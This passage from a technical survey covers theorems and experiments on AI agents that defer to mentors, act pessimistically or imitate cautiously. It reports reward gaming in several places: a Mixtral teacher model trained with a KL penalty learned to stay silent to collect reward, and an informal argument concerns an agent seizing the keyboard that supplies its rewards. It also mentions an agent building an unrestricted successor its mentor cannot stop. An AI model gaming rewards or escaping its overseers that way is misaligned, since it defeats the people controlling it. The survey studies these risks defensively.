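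Plaut and colleagues also note that updating beliefs over all hypotheses is intractable without strong assumptions, and that Kosoy assumes finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. The computation is trivial for three drugs, but for a long list of hypotheses the agent would have to find the best policy under every hypothesis and update its belief in each one at every step.

The most serious limitation is that the true hypothesis must be on the list. Suppose drug B is fatal and none of the three hypotheses allows for this. The surgeon would never give B, but under every listed hypothesis they sometimes do. The robot has a one in three chance of drawing hypothesis 2 on the first step, and if it does, it gives B without asking and kills the patient. Plaut and colleagues' robot would have asked, because it starts with no stored answers.

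The second 2017 post extends the approach to infinite lists, but each list must still contain the true hypothesis. Kosoy's *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* includes both traps and the case where the true hypothesis is missing from the list among the key problems for a theory of intelligent agents. An agent can usually compute only with hypotheses simpler than itself, while the real world is more complex than the agent and may contain others like it. Adding more hypotheses makes it more likely that one is true, but the bounds for this agent become uninformative long before the list could describe an operating theatre.

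## Proofs for pessimistic agents and cautious imitators

Kosoy's bounds are informative only for a short list of hypotheses. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows an infinite list, which can contain every world that a computer program could simulate. A world-model's predictions can depend on everything that has happened so far, so the agent can consider worlds in which a drug works a hundred times and then kills the patient. The paper ignores how much computation such a list would require, and its agent plans for the worst of the more probable worlds.

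### Planning for the worst plausible world

An agent's posterior is the set of probabilities it gives its hypotheses after updating on what it has observed. At each time step, the agent takes world-models in order from most to least probable until their combined posterior probability exceeds β. It scores each policy by its lowest value in any of these models and follows the policy with the highest score. A policy's value is its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, on a scale from 0 to 1.

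Suppose the surgical robot can close a vessel with a standard technique or a new one, and has three world-models:

| World-model | Probability | Value of the new technique | Value of the standard technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| B | 25% | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| C | 5% | 0 | 0.70 |

An agent that maximised average value would choose the new technique, which averages 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the standard one. With β at 90%, the pessimistic agent makes the same choice because it keeps only models A and B, and the worst case is 0.85 for the new technique and 0.75 for the standard one. With β at 99%, it must also keep model C. The worst case for the new technique is then 0, so it uses the standard technique, which is worth at least 0.70.

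### When the agent asks

A robot that always avoided the new technique would never find out whether model C was true. Cohen and Hutter therefore add a mentor, but for a different purpose than in the proofs so far. Pessimism keeps their agent safe, and the mentor keeps it from settling for too little reward. On each time step, the agent decides whether to ask as follows:

1. It draws a world-model at random, with chances equal to the posterior.
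2. It draws a model of the mentor in the same way, from a second posterior that it updates whenever it sees the mentor act.
3. It calculates the value of that mentor's policy in that world.
4. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. It also defers whenever its own worst-case value is 0.

In the example with β at 99%, the robot's own worst-case value is 0.70. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to the surgeon using either technique, and the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If the robot draws model A and a surgeon who uses the new technique, the surgeon's value is 0.25 higher than the robot's, and the margin has a 12.5% chance of being smaller than that. Over all combinations, the chance of a query is about 7%.

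Because the margin can be tiny, the robot sometimes asks the surgeon for help even when the surgeon's advantage is slight. If the surgeon then uses the new technique and the patient does well, model C loses probability, and the robot may eventually adopt the technique.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy is at least as high as the mentor's in the limit, and the probability of a query goes to zero. They assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are on the agent's lists, and that the agent's actual rewards never fall below some fixed positive amount.

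Like the forgiving definitions of regret, this comparison starts from the agent's current position, so a robot that had already killed its patient would pass. Protection against catastrophe therefore has to come from their other main theorem, which covers any event that has never happened before, such as cutting a particular artery. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause such an event unless the mentor has caused it first.

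### How the agent avoids bad events without a definition of "bad"

The agent's list also contains a twin of the true world. The two are identical until someone cuts the artery, after which every reward in the twin is 0 forever.

The robot's observations so far can't count against the twin, because both models have made the same predictions. If the twin starts out a thousand times less probable than the true model, it stays that way as long as the artery is uncut. Once the true model has a probability of 90%, the twin has 0.09%, and an agent with β at 99.95% has to consider it. In the twin, any plan that begins by cutting the artery is worth 0, so the plan's worst-case value is 0. The robot chooses another plan if one has a worst-case value above 0, and otherwise defers to the surgeon.

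In another twin, disaster follows the first time the robot opens a window. The agent avoids every kind of novelty that its world-models can detect, so its designers don't have to specify which new events are harmful. If the surgeon cuts the artery and the rewards continue, the twin that predicted disaster from the cut was wrong, and its probability falls to zero. The robot may later make the same cut itself, because there is now a precedent.

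The theorem covers only events that a world-model can detect within the time and memory limits the designers set for the whole list. Within those limits, it covers harms that people would not recognise until much later. It also implies that the agent probably never takes an action the mentor would never take, provided that a world-model can identify those actions.

### How pessimistic the agent has to be

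The probability that the agent never causes a given event first is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w,

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the event's twin. If w is 0.1%, setting β to 99.999% limits the chance of failure to 1%, while setting it to 99.9% guarantees nothing. The agent can fail because misleading observations might temporarily make the true model, and the twin with it, too improbable to keep. The chance that the true model's probability ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 in 100, and the same rule holds for any other factor.

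On an infinite list, most starting probabilities must be extremely small. A common choice halves the probability for each additional bit in the program that describes the world. A twin whose program is 100 bits long then starts with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and β would have to be within 10⁻³² of 1 to limit the chance of failure to 1%.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the mentor could take every action for an initial period. The true model would become much more probable during that period, and the theorem would apply from then on. But this cannot change the ratio between the probabilities of the true model and its twin. If it takes 20 bits to describe the event, the twin remains about a million times less probable, and β must still be at least 99.999999%.

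At such levels the agent may have to consider a vast number of models, and the more it includes, the more plans have a worst-case value of 0. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Chris Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Their theorems guarantee that the agent eventually matches its mentor at any β below 1, but they don't limit how long this takes.

### Surpassing the mentor, and tampering with rewards

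Cohen and Hutter wondered whether extreme pessimism would make the agent indistinguishable from its mentor. They showed that it would not, using the example of a mentor who flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1 point, and tails, which earns half a point. For any β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, so it earns more than the mentor's average of 0.75.

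For complex tasks, the argument is only informal. The argument is that an agent that is 99% pessimistic can act on any pattern in its observations that is more than 99% likely to be real, and that people very often miss such patterns.

Cohen and Hutter also argue informally, without claiming to settle the matter, that pessimism discourages an agent from seizing control of its reward. Suppose an operator types the robot's rewards on a keyboard. One world-model might equate reward with whatever someone types, and another with how satisfied the operator is. The first model would predict very high reward for taking over the keyboard, and the second very low reward. An ordinary agent might try it to find out which model is right, but a pessimistic agent that keeps both models judges the plan by the second model's low prediction.

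### An imitator that acts only where its models agree

An agent without a reward has no reason to take over the keyboard. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) design an agent that only tries to act as its mentor would. They call the agent an imitator and the mentor a demonstrator.

The imitator keeps a posterior over possible mentor policies, each of which gives a probability for every action. It treats a policy as plausible if the policy's posterior probability is at least α times the combined probability of that policy and all more probable ones. Suppose three policies have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, and α is 0.1. The second is plausible because 15% is more than a tenth of 95%, but the third is not, because 5% is less than a tenth of 100%.

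The imitator then takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible policy gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator queries the mentor with the probability that is left over:

| | Cut | Pause | Query |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plausible policy | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Second plausible policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Imitator | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The robot would never ask if the two policies were identical, and it would always ask if one always cut and the other always paused. If any plausible policy gives an action zero probability, the robot never takes that action on its own.

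Unlike the algorithm of Plaut and colleagues, the method therefore needs no measure of distance between situations. Doubt about what the mentor would do is enough to trigger a query.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor's true policy remains plausible throughout an endless run with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is now that policy's starting probability. If w is 0.001 and α is 0.00001, this is 99%. They also limit how often the imitator asks. If θ is the probability of a query on a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over the whole run is at most

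s = A × (24/w + 12) / α³,

where A is the number of actions. Because this sum is finite, queries must become rarer, although they need never stop. The sum of the cubed differences between the imitator's and the mentor's action probabilities has a similar limit, as long as the true policy stays plausible.

### How much likelier a rare event becomes

The probability that the imitator takes a given action on its own is never higher than the mentor's probability of taking it, as long as the mentor's true policy is among the plausible ones. Queries can raise the action's total probability above the mentor's. If the surgeon's true policy in the example is the first one, the robot pauses on its own with probability 0.3, and in the 20% of cases where it asks, the surgeon pauses 30% of the time. The total is 0.36, or 1.2 times the surgeon's 0.3. In general, if the query probability at a step is θ,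 an action is at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be under the mentor.

Over t steps, any particular course of events is therefore at most

(1 + θ₁) × (1 + θ₂) × … × (1 + θ_t)

times as likely as if the mentor had acted throughout. If the query probabilities add up to 5, this factor is at most *e*⁵, or about 148. An accident that could happen only in such runs, and had a one in a million chance under the surgeon, would have at most about a 1 in 6,700 chance under the robot.

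An accident might also happen mainly in unusual runs with many more queries than expected, so the factor for an average run isn't enough. Cohen and colleagues allow for this in their final theorem. If the mentor would cause an event within t steps with probability p, the chance that it happens under the imitator while the true policy stays plausible is at most

t² × s / (log(t² × s / 27p) − 3 log log(1 + (t² × s)^(1/3) / (3 × p^(1/3))))³.

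This bound goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. It is below 1 only if p is smaller than about *e* to the power of −(t² × s)^(1/3). With two actions and the values of w and α above, s is about 5 × 10¹⁹. Even for a run of 1,000 steps, p must be below *e* to the power of −360 million for the bound to be informative. The theorem is therefore informative mainly about events the mentor would never cause, since any finite factor times zero is zero.

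The theorem also requires what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, meaning that neither the environment nor the mentor reacts to who chose an action. A surgeon who became careless after watching the robot work well for a month would violate this condition.

### A simulated travel agency

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a small simulation of a travel agency. An employee recommends restaurants to three clients by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star or plenty of vegetarian options. For each client and question, the employee answers yes with a fixed probability of one third, two thirds or 1. This gives 3¹² (531,441) possible policies, and the imitator has to learn which one the employee follows.

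A client quits if the recommendations become a hundred times more likely under some other set of probabilities than under the one the client wants. A client who always wants a restaurant with a Michelin star quits after a single recommendation without one, so some individual mistakes cannot be undone.

Over 20 runs with α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator made an average of 487 queries in 32,768 time steps (1.5% of steps), and no client quit. Clients needed a recommendation on only about three steps in eight, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of the recommendations.

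In one run, after 1,000 steps, the imitator was considering a particular combination of answers for the second client. The employee would have chosen it with 22% probability. The plausible policies gave it probabilities from 11% to 44%, so the imitator chose it on its own with 11% probability.

The imitator did far better here than the theorems guarantee. If all policies start with equal probability, the bound on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum cannot exceed 32,768 in a run of that length. The factor of 1 + θ is also loose. It is 2 when the imitator is certain to ask, even though the mentor then chooses the action and the risk is exactly the mentor's.

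The simulation was also an easy test. The employee's policy was on the list by design, and the answers to the twelve questions were independent, so the computer could update the probabilities for each question separately. Cohen and colleagues present the simulation as a toy example and do not compare the imitator with simpler methods.

### Computation, missing hypotheses and slow convergence

An exact Bayesian agent has to check every hypothesis against everything it has observed. There are more than 10¹⁵ strings of up to 50 bits, each a possible program, and a useful model of an operating theatre would be far longer than 50 bits. The pessimistic agent must also plan. With two actions and two possible observations per step, the next 20 steps could go in about 10¹² ways, and the agent has to evaluate them under every world-model it keeps.

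Cohen and Hutter accept that their agent is tractable only with a very simple list of models. They hope that approximations will preserve its safety, and they expect any good way to approximate Bayesian reasoning to help their agent too. The imitator only predicts the mentor, so it avoids planning, but it still needs the posterior over all policies.

Both proofs also require the list of candidates to include the true one. For world-models, Cohen and Hutter argue that a list of all computable worlds is large enough to make this assumption innocuous. In the imitation paper, Cohen and colleagues concede that a computer model will always differ somewhat from a real mentor. They find it plausible that the imitator would still rarely cause harm if the closest policy on its list rarely did, but leave the proof to others. A longer list weakens these bounds because it lowers each candidate's starting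 probability.

The pessimistic agent's safety theorem holds for its whole run, but the results on its reward and queries hold only in the limit. Cohen and Hutter would have preferred finite bounds, but knew of none for the performance of agents in such general environments. The imitator has finite bounds, but they are very weak. Since α must be smaller than w, the bound on queries grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w, so halving w makes it about 16 times larger.

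Cohen and colleagues suggest reducing this problem by having the mentor take every action at first. If half of the candidate policies confidently made a wrong prediction at each step, w would double every step and be about a million times larger after 20 steps. In the worst case, though, each wrong policy differs from the true one on a single step, so the initial period would help very little.

### Golden Handcuffs, a simpler pessimistic agent

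*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) changes the scale of rewards instead of taking the worst case over a set of models. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a large negative reward, −L, possible. An agent that has learned to expect rewards near 1 has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose.

The agent maximises expected value as usual, but hands control to a mentor whenever its highest achievable expected value is −1 or below. Suppose L is 999 and the agent otherwise expects the full reward of 1. A 0.2% chance of receiving −999 forever lowers the expected value to −1, so the mentor takes over.

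Whether an event counts as new depends on the length of the shortest program that could read the history so far and stop at exactly that moment. "Stop when someone first cuts the artery" is a short program. Before anyone has made the cut, the agent can't rule out worlds in which the reward becomes −L at that point, and those worlds are more probable when the program is shorter.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that when the agent acts on its own, it is never the first to cause an event if L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is an unknown constant. The 2020 theorem gives only a high probability, which also depends on how complex the true world is. But the new guarantee requires L to double with each extra bit of K. The limit on how many times the agent calls a mentor for safety grows in proportion to L, although it stays finite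 over an endless run.

The agent also lets a mentor take over at random, so that it can learn from what the mentor does. The chance of starting such a stretch on step t is t^(−1/3), and the stretches slowly become longer. For an agent that looks about 100 steps ahead (a discount factor of 0.99), the schedule in the proof gives:

| Time step | Chance of starting a stretch | Steps per stretch | Share of steps under a mentor |
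|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 1% | 230 | 70% |
| One billion | 0.1% | 345 | 26% |
| One trillion | 0.01% | 460 | 4% |

In return, Ebtekar and Cohen obtain the rate that the 2020 paper lacked. Over T steps, the number of steps at which the agent's prospects are noticeably worse than its best mentor's grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), for any ε above zero. Cohen and Hutter had identified an obstacle, which is that an agent's confidence that it will never see a negative reward can grow more slowly than any computable function. Ebtekar and Cohen avoid it because their proof needs only confidence about the near future, which grows much faster. As in the 2020 paper, the comparison with the mentors starts from the agent's current position.

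The new agent is still not computable, and it avoids beneficial as well as harmful novelty. If a cure required a step no mentor would ever take, the agent might never take that step either. The mentors must also stay safe when they take over in a situation the agent has created. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without its restrictions, and that a mentor could be unable to stop this.

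### Applying the imitator to language models

Developers of language models already use imitation to limit what a reward-seeking system does. They train a base model to predict human text, then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty for differing from the base model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence an observer should expect to see that the system is no longer following the base model.

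*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can fail if the base model is an ordinary Bayesian imitator, which averages over its candidate policies instead of taking the minimum. Each candidate again has a twin that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then pursues reward by any means, so past data cannot rule the twin out. Suppose such twins have a combined probability of 0.1% and would certainly take a dangerous action that every other candidate would never take. The average then gives the action a 0.1% chance, and a system that always took it would incur a penalty of only about 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000.

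They looked for a similar effect in the language model Mixtral. One copy played a teacher and another a student, and the teacher earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Further training taught the teacher to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half a point. The teacher was usually silent even when the total KL divergence from the base model was limited to 10 per conversation, which is enough to make behaviour with a 1 in 22,000 chance under the base model the norm. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's teaching above the trained model's in about 85% of pairs of transcripts.

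The experiment shows that a system can exploit simple behaviour that its base model fails to rule out. It doesn't test the full theorem, and the paper acknowledges that the systems used were too weak for that.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose using the cautious imitator as the base model. With high probability, it never gives an action a higher chance than the mentor does, so staying close to it is at least as strict as staying close to the mentor. In the example with the twins, the minimum probability of the dangerous action is 0 as long as one of the other candidates is plausible, so no finite penalty allows the system to take it. When the remaining options are too restricted for it to choose an action, the system should ask a person for help.

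When Cohen and colleagues wrote the paper, nobody had a practical way to build such a base model, so they could not test the remedy. One possible approximation is to train several models and use the lowest probability that any of them gives to each action. They are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. If every model made the same mistake, their probabilities would agree and the system would not ask for help.

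## Models in which help is costly, mistaken or unavailable

The proofs so far count an agent's questions but attach no penalty to them, and they assume a mentor who is always available and safe to follow. Other models cover cases where asking carries a penalty, several agents share one person, answers are sometimes wrong, or there is nobody to ask. Most of these models deal only with losses that later gains can offset, such as delays, fees and limited prediction errors. The exception is Liaw and Plaut's model, in which the agent has no mentor and a single action can do unlimited damage.

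### When a question is worth its price

The simplest rule is to ask when the expected loss from acting alone exceeds the burden of asking plus the expected loss that remains after an imperfect answer. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, apply this rule to a robot arm that has just failed at a task, such as lifting an object. The robot can act on its own diagnosis of what went wrong or ask a person first.

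Costs are in units of one retry. The right repair costs 1. A wrong repair adds 10 because the robot must undo it and start again, which brings the total to 11. A question costs 3. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time.

If *p* is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, acting alone costs on average

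p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p.

If the robot asks, it pays 3 and follows any cause the person names. After an unhelpful answer, it falls back on its own diagnosis. The average cost is

3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.05 × 11 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) = 6 − 1.5p.

The two costs are equal when *p* is about 0.588. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because acting costs 7.0 and asking costs 5.4. At 80%, acting costs 3.0 and asking costs 4.8, so it should act.

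For any other price *c*, the threshold is (8 − c) / 8.5:

| Price of a question | Ask if the robot's own diagnosis is right less often than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 6 | 24% |
| 10 | Never ask |

Even a robot whose diagnosis is always wrong saves only 8 by asking, so it should never pay more than that.

If a wrong repair adds *w* to the cost instead of 10, the same formula gives a threshold of (0.8w − c) / (0.85w). As *w* grows, the price *c* matters less and the threshold approaches 94%. It goes no higher because about 6% of the answers that name a cause are wrong. A robot that is right more than 94% of the time does better without asking, even if questions are free.

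The rule therefore doesn't make a robot safe when a wrong repair is fatal. A robot whose own diagnosis is right 40% of the time still makes a wrong repair in 14% of cases after asking. It would have a 22% chance of repairing ten such failures without a mistake. The rule selects the option with the lower loss but doesn't limit the remaining risk. In Pathak and Krishna's study, the robot can repair every error.

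### Six models that ignored the price

Pathak and Krishna tested the rule in a simulator, where they knew the cause of each failure because they had introduced it. An object might slip, for example, because the grip was too weak, the object too heavy or its surface too slippery. Six openly available vision-language models, which take images as well as text, received frames from the robot's camera and chose between acting and asking.

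Given only images, none of the models diagnosed why objects slipped more accurately than always guessing the most common cause, which is right 40% of the time. Two of the models the researchers studied most closely were right about 32% of the time. At that accuracy, the robot should ask if the cost of a question is less than about 5.3, and otherwise act on its own diagnosis.

No model changed its behaviour in this way when the stated price of asking rose from 1 to 10. Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral and Cosmos3-Nano asked every time at every price. At a price of 10, asking cost Qwen2.5-VL about 5 or 6 units more per slipped object than acting would have. Llama asked after only 19% to 29% of failures, which wasted up to 5 units per failure when the price was low. Cosmos-Reason2 asked after 11% to 89% of failures, depending on the wording of the instructions, but the price hardly affected how often it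 asked.

A model can't apply the rule without a good estimate of its own accuracy, which these models lacked. Qwen2.5-VL reported 50% confidence for every slipped object. Cosmos-Reason2 reported 100%, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. Apparent caution could also result from the order of the answer options. Qwen2.5-VL chose "cannot be determined" for every slipped object when that option came last, but for only 3% to 6% of them when it came first. Pathak and Krishna therefore advise operators to stage failures before a robot goes into use, measure how often its diagnoses are right, and calculate the threshold from that.

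When the models did ask, the answer helped a great deal. Four models reached the right diagnosis in 70% to 81% of the cases where they asked, close to the 80% reliability of the simulated person. But that person's answers used nearly the same words as the list of possible causes. When the person only hinted at the cause, for example by describing how the object slid out of the fingers, Qwen2.5-VL dropped from 79% to 54% and Cosmos3-Nano from 77% to 48%, while the other two models dropped much less.

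Sometimes the robot can get information from its own sensors at a smaller penalty than asking a person. A small program trained on data from the force sensors in the robot's wrist and gripper identified the cause of a slip 99% of the time, while the best program trained on images reached 55%. Adding a ten-line summary of the force data to the images raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 31% to 51%. If reading the sensors carries a penalty of 0.5, the average total penalty is about 6.4, compared with 7.9 for acting at once. Asking a person is still better if the penalty for asking is 3, which brings the average total to 5.5, but not if it is 6, which brings the total to 8.5.

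### One person and several agents

A fixed penalty for each question only roughly reflects the value of a person's attention, which depends on who else needs it. In the million-step example from Plaut and colleagues' safety proof, the robot asked for help on about 11% of its steps, or roughly 111,000 times. Ten such robots would ask more questions than one surgeon could answer at one per step.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies agents that share one person who can answer their questions. Each agent has its own task and lacks one piece of information, such as the longest acceptable delivery time for a purchase. In each period, it can search old records for the information, do other work on the task, or wait. It can also submit a question and carry on while the question is open, and it withdraws the question if a search succeeds. The person is available in only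 some periods and answers at most one question in each. Each period that a task is unfinished adds a cost, which is higher for urgent tasks. Searches, interruptions and answers also add costs.

An agent with no other work left must decide how long to keep searching. Every failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the information at all. While a question is open and the person is away, another search is worthwhile if

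q × (η + w/a) > c.

Here *q* is the chance that the search succeeds, η is the cost of an answer, *w* is the cost of one period's delay, *a* is the chance that the person is available in a period, and *c* is the cost of a search. A successful search saves the cost of an answer and of an average wait of 1/*a* periods. Suppose η and *w* are 1, *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1, so that success saves 3. If there is a 60% chance that the records contain the information, and each search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 30% chance of success and is worth 0.9, well above its cost. After five failures the chance is about 2%, so another search is worth about 0.07, which is less than its cost, and the agent should stop.

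Wang and colleagues prove that having other work to do can make an agent ask for help sooner. An idle agent loses nothing by searching first. An agent with other work would have to interrupt it to search, but can keep working while the person answers. In one of their examples, adding one unit of other work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, and asking this often is optimal. A low query rate therefore does not always mean that an agent uses its mentor's time well.

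### Which question to answer first

The best order for answering questions depends on all the tasks together. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the person is always available and the fees are small. Task A costs 4 per period of delay, and its agent has a 75% chance of finding the information with one search. Task B costs 1 per period, with a 10% chance. Task C costs 0.5 per period, and only the person has the information. The expected total costs are:

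| Tasks waiting | Person answers A first | Person answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 |

When only tasks A and B are waiting, the person should answer A, the urgent one. When task C joins them, the person should answer B first, although A and B have not changed. Answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting, but if the person answers B first, A's agent will probably find the information itself in the meantime, leaving only C. Therefore, no score calculated from each task separately can always give the right order.

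A computer can find the best plan for a few tasks, but the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues propose an approximation called the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It calculates the lowest possible cost of each task if no other task needed the person, and of each pair of tasks if the two shared the person. The pair's cost minus the two single-task costs is the extra cost of sharing. Suppose that two agents can get their information only from the person, have no other work, and lose 4 and 1 per period of delay. If the person is available half the time, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so the extra cost is 2. The policy estimates the future cost of any situation by adding up the single-task costs and the extra costs for all pairs. In each period, it picks the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future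 cost.

In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this policy's cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum, and 1.87% above it in the worst case. Without the pair prices, the same method's cost was 1.24% above the optimum on average and 21% above it in the worst case. Always asking about the most urgent task raised the average to 31% above the optimum. Wang and colleagues also prove that the policy is optimal when at most two tasks lack information, and that its cost is at most twice the optimum once no search can succeed. For 48 tasks, where they could not calculate the optimum, the policy's cost was 12% lower than that of the method without pair prices. The policy needs estimates of how often searches succeed and how often the person is available. When these estimates were wrong, its cost was still less than 1% above the optimum on average, but reached 10% above it for some sets of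 tasks.

They also ran the policy with language-model agents that chose suppliers for four purchases at a time. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the policy saved 11% on average compared with the method without pair prices, though the saving varied widely between the ten sets of purchases. The agents made no errors, so the trial tested only the coordination.

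Nobody in this model can do irreparable harm, because answers and successful searches are always correct, agents never act on a guess, and each period of waiting carries a fixed penalty. If four surgical robots shared a surgeon, a patient could die while a robot waited for help, and a fixed penalty per period would not represent that harm.

### Correcting an answer after paying for it

A wrong answer can still be useful if its error is predictable. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that predicts a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, and can pay an expert for a second prediction. The expert may be a person or another model. Before buying an answer, the learner fixes a rule for correcting it, then applies that rule to the answer. It sees the true outcome after every round, whether or not it bought an answer.

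Suppose the learner's own predictions have an average squared error of 3, and an expert who charges 1 per answer is always exactly 2 degrees too high. If the learner uses the answer unchanged, its total loss (squared error plus the fee) is 2² + 1 = 5, so asking is worse than predicting alone. If it subtracts the full 2 degrees, the loss is only 1. But a learner that has so far learned to subtract only half a degree has a loss of 1.5² + 1 = 3.25, which is still more than 3. If it stops asking at that point, it will never learn the full correction.

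Montreuil and colleagues' algorithm allows for this by limiting how far losses from unfinished corrections can distort its estimate of an expert's value, and by giving a bonus to experts whose corrected answers might still prove worthwhile. Over T rounds, its expected cost exceeds that of the best choice of experts and corrections by at most order √T × log(T + 1). The proof requires known limits on all errors. It also requires simple formulas, based on information available before the purchase, for the best correction for each expert and the expected loss with and without an answer.

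On one artificial and three weather data sets, the algorithm cost 2% to 7% less than the best of seven methods that used answers unchanged. Unlike the six models in the robot study, it also bought answers less often as the price rose. With settings tuned for each price, the share of rounds on which it bought an answer fell from 96% to 0.1% as the fee rose fiftyfold. Most of its advantage seems to come from the corrections, because a simpler rule for choosing when to buy did equally well on three of the four data sets with the same corrections.

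These losses are ordinary because the squared error has an upper limit and a forecast does not change the weather. A robot could learn this way that its surgeon tends to overestimate blood loss, but it could not safely learn that the surgeon's preferred drug is fatal, because it would first have to see the drug kill someone.

Some errors also leave the learner with no information it could use to correct them. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) includes a proof about a learner that asks several sources which of two options is better. Suppose choosing the worse option loses 0.1 points and every source answers by flipping a coin. The learner can then do no better than guess. Either option could be the better one, and in at least one of these two cases the learner loses an average of 50 points or more over 1,000 rounds. Adding more such sources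 would not help. In general, the unavoidable loss grows in proportion to the total error the sources are allowed to make.

### Mistaken and adversarial experts

Errors do more damage when the learner doesn't expect them. In *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025) study a learner that repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown results, alongside an expert who knows which action is best. The learner sees the results of the expert's actions but not which actions the expert took, and it doesn't ask questions.

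If the expert always takes the best action, results collected before the learner starts reduce the limit on its expected regret to

C × √(T × (H − I)).

H measures the learner's initial uncertainty about which action is best, I is the average amount by which the expert's results reduce that uncertainty, and C depends on the problem. If 50 actions are equally likely to be best, H is the natural logarithm of 50, or about 3.9. If the expert's results always narrowed these to two equally likely candidates, the remaining uncertainty would be about 0.7, and the limit would fall by 58%.

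A learner that wrongly believes its expert is perfect can become more certain of a falsehood with every result it sees. Suppose a robot considers two possibilities:

| | Patients stabilised by drug A | Patients stabilised by drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility 1 (true) | 90% | 30% |
| Possibility 2 (false) | 30% | 60% |

The robot assumes that the surgeon always gives the better drug, so it expects to see either 90% or 60% of the surgeon's patients stabilise. But the surgeon gives drug A only 70% of the time, and 72% of patients stabilise. Under Bayes' rule, this result fits the false possibility, 60%, better than the true one. After 100 patients, the evidence typically favours the false possibility by about 15,000 to 1, so the robot gives drug B. If the surgeon gave drug A more than about 79% of the time, the robot would reach the right conclusion, though more slowly than with a perfect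 surgeon.

An adversarial expert can deliberately cause such an error by producing results that would be normal if a bad action were the best one. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that once the share of misleading results passes a threshold, the learner becomes "confidently wrong" and its regret grows in proportion to T. In their simulations, an adversarial expert could leave the learner worse off than having no expert, while an expert who chose other actions at random was at worst useless.

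Their remedy is to treat the expert's reliability as another unknown, so the learner keeps probabilities for how the expert chooses actions as well as for how the world works. At each step it learns either from the expert's result or from its own, whichever it expects to reveal more about the best action. They tested this with an expert who took the best action about half the time and otherwise chose at random. A learner that trusted the expert completely kept having high regret, while one that modelled the expert came to rely on its own results. The method assumes that the expert's habits never change and that the expert can't fabricate results.

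It also assumes that the learner can safely check the expert against its own experience. In the example with two drugs, the robot would have to give drug B about 50 times before its results brought the odds back to even. That may be tolerable if drug B is less effective, but not if it is fatal. Jarne Ornia and colleagues' model covers only the tolerable case, because its rewards are bounded.

Most of the proofs about catastrophe avoid the problem of mistaken help by judging the agent against its mentor. Having several mentors helps with reward but not with safety. In Ebtekar and Cohen's proof, the best mentor sets the standard for reward, so adding a poor one doesn't lower it. But a single careless mentor can remove the protection against a new kind of event by causing that event first.

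### An agent that can only act or abstain

Liaw and Plaut remove the mentor and instead let the agent abstain, or do nothing. At each time step, the agent sees a situation described by *n* numbers and either abstains or commits, which means following a policy it already has. Abstaining earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent observes a noisy version of the reward only when it commits.

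The point where all *n* numbers are zero represents a completely familiar situation, in which committing is worthwhile, and distance from that point measures unfamiliarity. The reward for committing can change by at most L per unit of distance, so the possible damage grows with unfamiliarity. Regret is the difference in reward between the agent and one that always knows which option is better.

Their first impossibility theorem, that an agent that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret, has a short proof. Suppose committing in situation *x* earns 1 − L × ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the distance from the familiar point. The expected regret from the first step is then at least

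L × (average distance) − 1.

For some probability distributions, very distant situations are rare but so far away that the average distance is infinite. The expected regret is then infinite too. Waiting a fixed number of steps before the first commitment doesn't make it finite, and neither does committing with some fixed probability instead of always.

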